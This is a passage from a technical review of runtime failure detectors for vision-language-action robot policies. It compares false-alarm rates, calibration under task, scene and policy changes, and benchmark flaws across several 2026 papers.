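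*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports a false-alarm rate near its target. Its detector uses a model trained to predict what the camera should see if the robot's planned actions work, and raises an alarm when the real images differ too much from the prediction. In simulation, with a 5% target, it flagged 4.8% of successful rollouts. Eight other detectors calibrated in the same way flagged 4.9 to 5.4%, and a constant threshold tuned on validation data flagged 7.1%. The main text does not name the tasks that supplied the successful rollouts used for calibration, so the 4.8% cannot count as a result for unseen tasks. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, and that a change of tasks requires recalibration and new tests.

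*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a separate threshold for each task, using 20 successful runs per task in simulation and ten on a physical robot. Its detector scores how much two fine-tuned copies of the policy disagree. In tests that included altered scenes, this detector raised false alarms on 19% of successful runs, compared with 42% and 46% for two novelty scores. The main text gives no target rate for these figures, so we can compare the detectors with each other but not with their targets. Thresholds set from only ten or 20 successes are also imprecise.

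### What other papers report instead

Most papers that test on held-out tasks don't report a realized false-alarm rate that can be compared with a target. Park et al. calibrate Hide-and-Seek with a functional band, but their main LIBERO-10 table reports balanced accuracy, weighted accuracy and time-weighted accuracy, which each combine caught failures and false alarms in a single number. Ma et al. and Bhardwaj et al. compare detectors on unseen tasks mainly by ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. *SAFE* does include curves, but its main results are ROC-AUCs and plots of balanced accuracy.

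Balanced accuracy is a poor indicator of how far false-alarm rates drift from their targets. On the unseen LIBERO-X tasks, VLA-TuG's false-alarm rate climbs from 16 to 79% as the max-conformal target rises from 10 to 50%, but its balanced accuracy (the mean of its early-detection rate and its share of successes without an alarm) stays between 55 and 63%.

Still, a high enough balanced accuracy limits the false-alarm rate. For a given balanced accuracy, the false-alarm rate is highest if the detector catches every failure, and it then equals twice the difference between 100% and the balanced accuracy. The targets that Park and colleagues used average 20%. The highest possible false-alarm rates for Hide-and-Seek on unseen tasks are as follows.

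| Test | Balanced accuracy, unseen (%) | Highest possible false-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 89.2 | 21.6 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 83.4 | 33.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71.3 | 57.4 |
| π0.5, physical xArm, cubes | 91.4 | 17.2 |
| π0.5, physical xArm, kitchen | 97.2 | 5.6 |

With π0 on LIBERO-10, the average realized rate exceeded the average target by less than two points, if at all, and on the xArm it must have been below 20% if the same targets apply. This is evidence that thresholds can transfer, though the held-out tasks in these tests closely resemble the training tasks. On VLABench, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is too high to rule out a drift as large as the one on LIBERO-X. Reporting the false-alarm rate beside each balanced accuracy, which is computed from it, would settle the question.

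### False stops per 100 successful rollouts

Each false alarm stops the robot in the middle of an attempt that would have succeeded. On LIBERO-X, with a target of at most 20 such stops per 100 successful rollouts, a max-conformal threshold averaged 19 on seen tasks and 37 on unseen ones. The functional band averaged 18 and 31. Learn-then-Test averaged 10 and about 16 in the half of the runs where it set a threshold at all. The rate on a particular set of new tasks can differ substantially from these averages. For the max-conformal threshold, one standard deviation around the unseen-task average spans 23 to 51 false stops.

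Some of these stops are useful. Rao and colleagues found that many of their detector's false alarms came when the robot was struggling, for example when it had dropped an object and needed several tries to pick it up again. The simulator recorded a success because it checks only the final state. An operator might have wanted the alarm, particularly if the object was fragile. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what follows it. In *CheckVLA*, an alarm makes the policy replan its next movements without calling a person. The system intervened in 4.8% of undisturbed rollouts and caused failures in 2.1% of the continuations that would otherwise have succeeded.

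The number of false stops per failure caught also depends on how often the policy fails. At GR00T's failure rate of 58%, a 20% max-conformal target on unseen tasks would mean about 36 failures caught in time and 16 false stops in every 100 attempts. If a policy instead succeeded on 90 of 100 attempts and the detector's rates stayed the same, there would be 33 false stops for six failures caught in time. The rates on seen tasks would give 17 false stops for seven failures caught. Lowering the target to 10% would cut the false stops on unseen tasks to 14, but the detector would catch only three or four of the ten failures before they happen.

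## Results when the scene, the camera or the policy changes

A robot that can put a bowl on a plate may have to do it in another kitchen, under different lighting or for someone who words the request differently. Even though the task is the same, the new rollouts do not resemble those used to train and calibrate the failure detector. The same mismatch arises when a detector is applied to a different policy or moved from a simulator to a physical arm.

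*AED* (2024), short for adaptable error detection, is an early test of this kind for few-shot imitation policies, which imitate a few demonstrations of a task. Its benchmark has 322 base environments and 153 novel ones. The detector has to find errors in the novel environments while the robot is still moving, including errors that barely change the camera image. PrObe, the detector introduced with the benchmark, looks for patterns in the policy's features that separate normal states from errors, much as SAFE did a year later for VLAs. It consistently beat strong baselines across a wide range of few-shot policies. This comparison doesn't show how many false alarms to expect in a new room, but some of the 2026 tests on VLAs give at least a rough estimate.

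### Thresholds calibrated on the original scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured how SAFE's thresholds perform when the scene and the wording change. They trained a SAFE probe and calibrated its functional band on rollouts of LIBERO-Spatial, ten simulated tasks in which the robot moves a black bowl to a plate from different starting places. The 2,406 test rollouts came from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters LIBERO tasks in seven ways: background, camera, wording, lighting, image noise, object layout and the robot's starting pose. π0 succeeded in 64.3% of the test rollouts and OpenVLA in 28.8%.

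Their remedy, also called SAFECAST, adds contrast sets, which are small, deliberate changes to a familiar task that don't change its goal. In simulation, the researchers added distractor objects to the scene or had ChatGPT rephrase the instruction, then ran the policy again. For π0, this added 87 rollouts to the 452 for training the probe and 53 successes to the 45 for calibration.

The study reports F1, a score that combines missed failures and false alarms:

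F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed).

With π0 in simulation, both detectors caught practically every failure at every threshold, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from F1. At a 20% target, for example, SAFE's F1 was 0.769. If it caught all 860 failures, it raised about 517 false alarms among 1,546 successes, or 33%. The table gives false-alarm rates calculated this way. The true rates are slightly lower if the detectors missed a few failures.

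| Target (%) | SAFE, calibrated on original scenes (%) | SAFECAST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | 13 |
| 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 30 | 40 | 28 |
| 50 | 47 | 41 |

Whereas SAFE's excess mostly grew as the target rose on the new tasks of LIBERO-X, here it is largest at strict targets and disappears at 50%. This is plausibly because most successes in an altered scene still get ordinary probe scores, while a minority score far above anything in the calibration set. Contrast sets remove most of the excess, even though they directly cover only two of the seven kinds of change. At a 20% target, recalibrating the old probe raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.83, retraining it raised F1 to 0.84, and doing both raised it to 0.85, so either step alone gave most of the gain.

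Catching nearly every failure at the strictest threshold is suspiciously good, and elapsed time may account for some of it.

The remedy worked less well with OpenVLA. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under each detector's curve up to a given target false-alarm rate. This area can't exceed the false-alarm rate the detector actually reached. With OpenVLA and a 20% target, SAFECAST's area was 0.31, so it raised an alarm on at least 31% of successes. These areas are not comparable with ROC-AUCs elsewhere, because they leave out the part of the curve before the strictest threshold, and a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of 0.5.

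On a physical Franka arm, the test rollouts included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. Here SAFE's threshold was too high with π0. At a 20% target, its F1 was 0.26, which corresponds to catching about 15% of the failures. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.43, which corresponds to catching about 30%. A detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.73, because π0 failed in more than half of the test rollouts. Calibration used only 14 successful rollouts for SAFE and up to 23 for SAFECAST. With π0-FAST at the same target, SAFE's F1 was 0.69 and SAFECAST's was 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a constant alarm.

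Adding altered lighting, table textures and sentence forms to the contrast sets generally gave worse results than using distractors and paraphrases alone. Whoever builds a contrast set also has to anticipate the changes the robot will meet, and contrast sets don't restore the conformal guarantee.

### A detector that needs no failure examples, on LIBERO-PRO

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, detect failures without training a probe. They make four copies of the policy, each with small random changes to some of its weights. The failure score is the variance among the actions that the copies and the original predict. All five start from the same random noise, so their predictions differ only because their weights do. Lee and Har reason that a small change in the weights should matter little in familiar situations,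 where the training data firmly determine the policy's behavior.

The paper tests π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which moves the objects, replaces the surroundings or changes the objects' appearance. For each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, it sets a constant threshold from 50 successful rollouts of the unaltered tasks, with a 5% target, and uses the same threshold on the altered versions. The test has 6,000 rollouts, and the table averages the results over the four groups.

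| What changed | π0.5 success rate | Weight changes: ROC-AUC | Weight changes: balanced accuracy | Action-chunk entropy: ROC-AUC | Repeated sampling: ROC-AUC | RND novelty score: ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 11–44% | 84 | 74% | 77 | 77 | 72 |
| Surroundings | 42–76% | 84 | 73% | 87 | 79 | 77 |
| Object appearance | 67–98% | 92 | 81% | 89 | 88 | 72 |

The method ranks rollouts better than repeated sampling in all 12 combinations, and action-chunk entropy beats the method only when the surroundings change. Results vary widely around the averages. The method's ROC-AUC is 64 when the objects move in the tasks that vary the target object. At the other extreme, one of the appearance tests contains only 11 failures in 500 rollouts. The scores use the highest value over the whole rollout, so elapsed time may inflate them.

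Lee and Har report balanced accuracy but not the false-alarm rate. Their average balanced accuracy of 76% allows a false-alarm rate of up to 48%. In the two best groups, balanced accuracy is about 90%, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, four times the target. On unaltered tasks, a threshold set from 50 successes would give a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

The novelty score results support the earlier argument that an unfamiliar scene does not necessarily mean the robot is failing. With new surroundings and tasks that varied the target object, π0.5 still succeeded in 76% of rollouts. Two novelty scores had a balanced accuracy of 51% on these rollouts. Their alarms on failures came almost immediately, so the scene itself may have triggered them.

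On a physical arm the order was reversed, and RND did better than the weight changes. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to put a green cup in a box, set the threshold on 20 successes with that cup, and tested on 50 rollouts with a black cup. RND had a ROC-AUC of 95 and a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 86 and 83% for the weight changes. The test covered one task and one changed object, so novelty may simply have coincided with difficulty. The best size for the weight changes, the method's main setting, was 0.6 for π0.5 in the LIBERO simulation but 0.1 on the arm, where at 0.3 the method already ranked failures below successes. Choosing the size took ten failed rollouts, so the method needs some failure data.

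### Familiar changes on a held-out task

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) give their detector examples of every kind of change before testing it. They ran OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, with 20 rollouts per task for each of the seven LIBERO-Plus changes (1,400 in all), and held out one task at a time. The held-out task is still similar to the others, since all ten end with a bowl on a plate.

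VLA-Scope uses the initial image and instruction to classify the kind of change. During the rollout, it combines that classification with statistics of the robot's actions and a running average of the policy's features. After 60 actions its ROC-AUC is 85.0, compared with 81.3 for ActProbe, 80.6 for SAFE-MLP and 74.1 for SAFE-LSTM. No rollout had ended by then, so elapsed time can't explain these scores. Differences in difficulty explain part of them, because the policy failed on 77.5% of rollouts with a changed camera and 27.5% of those with a changed layout, and a detector given only the predicted kind of change scored 67.4.

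The detector has no calibration set and raises an alarm whenever its estimated probability of failure reaches 0.5. Zhu and colleagues report that at action 60 the estimate is at or above this threshold for 70.7% of failures and 12.5% of successes. If earlier crossings also count, as they would for an operator who responds to the first alarm, the detector flags 83.5% of failures and 50.7% of successes by action 60. The final false-alarm rate is probably higher, because at least 598 of the 751 successful rollouts were still running 30 actions later. Many of these alarms are brief, and requiring the score to stay high for several steps might remove them but delay warnings.

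In actual use, the detector would score a rollout only if its first stage recognized the scene as changed. That stage missed 216 of the 1,400 altered rollouts, including 45 that failed, so those failures would not be scored.

### The same scores with two different policies

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on LIBERO-Plus and six physical tasks. The paper's own detector, also called VLA-FAIL, needs no failure data and combines two scores. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's current features and its features on its fine-tuning data. The second measures how much successive action chunks disagree where they overlap, relative to the speed of the planned motion. The detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. A conformal procedure sets the thresholds on calibration data,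 and they stay constant through the rollout.

Their main results use two measures that don't require choosing a single alarm threshold. The precision-recall area summarizes the share of alarms that are genuine against the share of failures caught, over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100. The delay area summarizes how late the alarms come, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end, and lower is better. Both depend on how often the policy fails, so figures are comparable only within a column. The table shows averages over LIBERO-Plus.

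| Score | X-VLA: precision-recall | X-VLA: delay | π0.5: precision-recall | π0.5: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | 94 | 0.18 | 72 | 0.47 |
| Chunk disagreement alone | 96 | 0.27 | 75 | 0.46 |
| Feature distance alone | 87 | 0.20 | 64 | 0.52 |
| STAC | 100 | 0.31 | 45 | 0.67 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 82 | 0.20 | 73 | 0.43 |

On the same altered tasks, STAC, which compares batches of plans, is almost perfect with X-VLA but has the worst of these scores with π0.5. A change of policy can therefore matter more than a change of scene. VLA-FAIL is the most dependable detector, though it doesn't always score highest, and it adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds per action chunk. On the physical tasks, with about 80 rollouts each, VLA-FAIL's area under the precision-recall curve ranges from 86 to 100 with X-VLA and from 63 to 96 with π0.5.

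These areas cover every threshold, so they don't give a false-alarm rate to compare with a target. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because the policy's features and plans may both look normal.

### Corrupted instructions in LIBERO-Plus

A flaw in LIBERO-Plus affects some of these results. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a new robot policy, reports that the benchmark's released evaluation program appends each alteration's parameters to most instructions. As a result, most of the 10,030 variants apply two changes at once. For example, a test meant to change only the camera also adds stray text to the instruction.

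The effect of correcting the instructions differs greatly between policies. When Clémente and colleagues corrected them, Fast-WAM's success rate rose from 51.5% to 70.8%, while NowWAM's stayed at 86.2%.

The tests of SAFECAST and VLA-FAIL on LIBERO-Plus probably used the corrupted instructions. The labels still correctly record which rollouts failed, and a detector should catch a failure whatever its cause. But the results no longer show how well a detector works when only the camera or lighting changes. The flaw could also exaggerate SAFECAST's benefit, because its contrast sets include reworded instructions, which may have prepared the probe and the threshold for the odd text throughout the test. Rerunning the simulated comparison with clean instructions would show how much of the improvement in false alarms remains.

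VLA-Scope uses the benchmark's alterations with its own sampling procedure, and its results suggest that its instructions did not contain the alteration parameters. A classifier reading only the text identified the kind of change in 27% of cases, where guessing gives 14%. If the instructions had contained the parameters, it should have been right almost every time. The physical tests are unaffected, and so are LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-X, which are separate benchmarks.

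### Moving a detector to another policy or robot

A probe like SAFE's uses the features of one policy, and another policy may arrange its features differently or have a different number of them. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the features with three statistics that have the same meaning for any policy, computed over a sliding window of recent steps.

- Action entropy, H(A_t), measures how varied the actions are. It collapses when the robot freezes and surges when it moves erratically.
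- The mutual information between successive actions, I(A_t; A_{t+1}) = H(A_{t+1}) − H(A_{t+1} | A_t), measures how much one action reduces the uncertainty about the next. It falls when the robot's motion loses coherence.
- The mutual information between an action and the change in the robot's observations around it, I(S_t, S_{t+1}; A_t), measures how closely the two are linked. It falls when the arm moves as if it held an object that it never grasped.

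These quantities are hard to estimate from thousands of numbers per step, so a small network first compresses the policy's internal representations of observations and actions. A separate small recurrent network then turns each quantity into a failure probability, and the detector averages the three probabilities. For each new policy or robot, the researchers refit the compression network using rollouts without outcome labels, but keep the recurrent networks and alarm threshold from the original policy.

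In the table, balanced accuracy is an average over ten points in the rollout. The last two columns give results for a version of SAFE that uses compressed features of the same size for every policy.

| Trained on → tested on | Tri-Info: ROC-AUC | Tri-Info: balanced accuracy | SAFE: ROC-AUC | SAFE: balanced accuracy | Compressed SAFE: ROC-AUC | Compressed SAFE: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
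| Same policy and setting (average of three) | 82 | 83% | 91 | 82% | 85 | 79% |
| π0 → π0.5, both on LIBERO | 82 | 90% | 64 | 50% | 74 | 81% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO → π0.5 on a physical arm, block into cup | 81 | 70% | 61 | 60% | 86 | 53% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO → ACT on a physical arm, cup onto plate | 89 | 82% | cannot run | cannot run | 79 | 58% |

ACT, in the last row, is a smaller imitation policy. SAFE ranks rollouts better than Tri-Info when nothing changes, but it loses most of its ranking ability with a new policy, while Tri-Info's ranking barely worsens. On the physical arm, Tri-Info's balanced accuracy is 70% for the block and 82% for the cup, with a threshold set entirely on simulated rollouts.

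On the block task, the compressed version of SAFE ranks failures better than Tri-Info, with a ROC-AUC of 86, but its balanced accuracy is 53% because the scores have shifted away from the old threshold. Recalibrating on the new robot might fix this, but users would get no advance warning that it was needed.

Several details weaken the case for Tri-Info. The block test has only 60 rollouts, so the 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The move from π0 to π0.5 changes the policy but stays on the same benchmark. In that row the balanced accuracy is higher than the ROC-AUC, which is unusual. Yang and colleagues cut all rollouts to the length of the shortest success for ROC-AUC but measure balanced accuracy at fractions of each rollout's progress. If those are fractions of the rollout's own length, elapsed time could have raised the balanced accuracy.

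The detector needs only modest access to the policy's internals. When the researchers computed the statistics from only the executed actions and joint readings, accuracy stayed at 88% on the original policy but fell from 87% to 79% on average over two transfer tests. A version using all eight statistics they had considered transferred worse, scoring 87% on the original policies but 74% after transfer, probably because the extra statistics captured patterns specific to the original setting.

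### Recordings from fourteen sources

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) combines 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used physical robots. The robot, the camera, the laboratory and the people who labeled the outcomes all change from one source to the next. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In other benchmarks, researchers often stage the failures, and a detector may learn to recognize the staging.

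The 13 detectors in the test are vision-language models. They receive the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and classify the attempt as a success or failure. This is easier than detecting a failure early enough to intervene, because the outcome is usually visible. Even so, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy across the sources. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

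The five detectors with extra training on robot failures all did worse than the models they were built from, and worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Training on one collection of failures evidently taught them things that did not hold elsewhere, and a test within that collection would not have revealed this.

Accuracy depended more on the evidence needed to judge success than on which robot was used. Models did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg went all the way into its hole, no model exceeded 60%. The models also tended to predict success when the images were ambiguous, and longer reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the recording to the region that shows the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points.

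A detector like SAFE can't be tested this way, because it reads the features of a running policy and the public recordings contain only images. Navasardyan and colleagues were able to combine 14 sources because every detector in their panel needs the same simple input. To run an equivalent test on detectors that monitor VLAs, several laboratories would need to save their policies' features, actions and outcomes in a common format, and record when each failure began.
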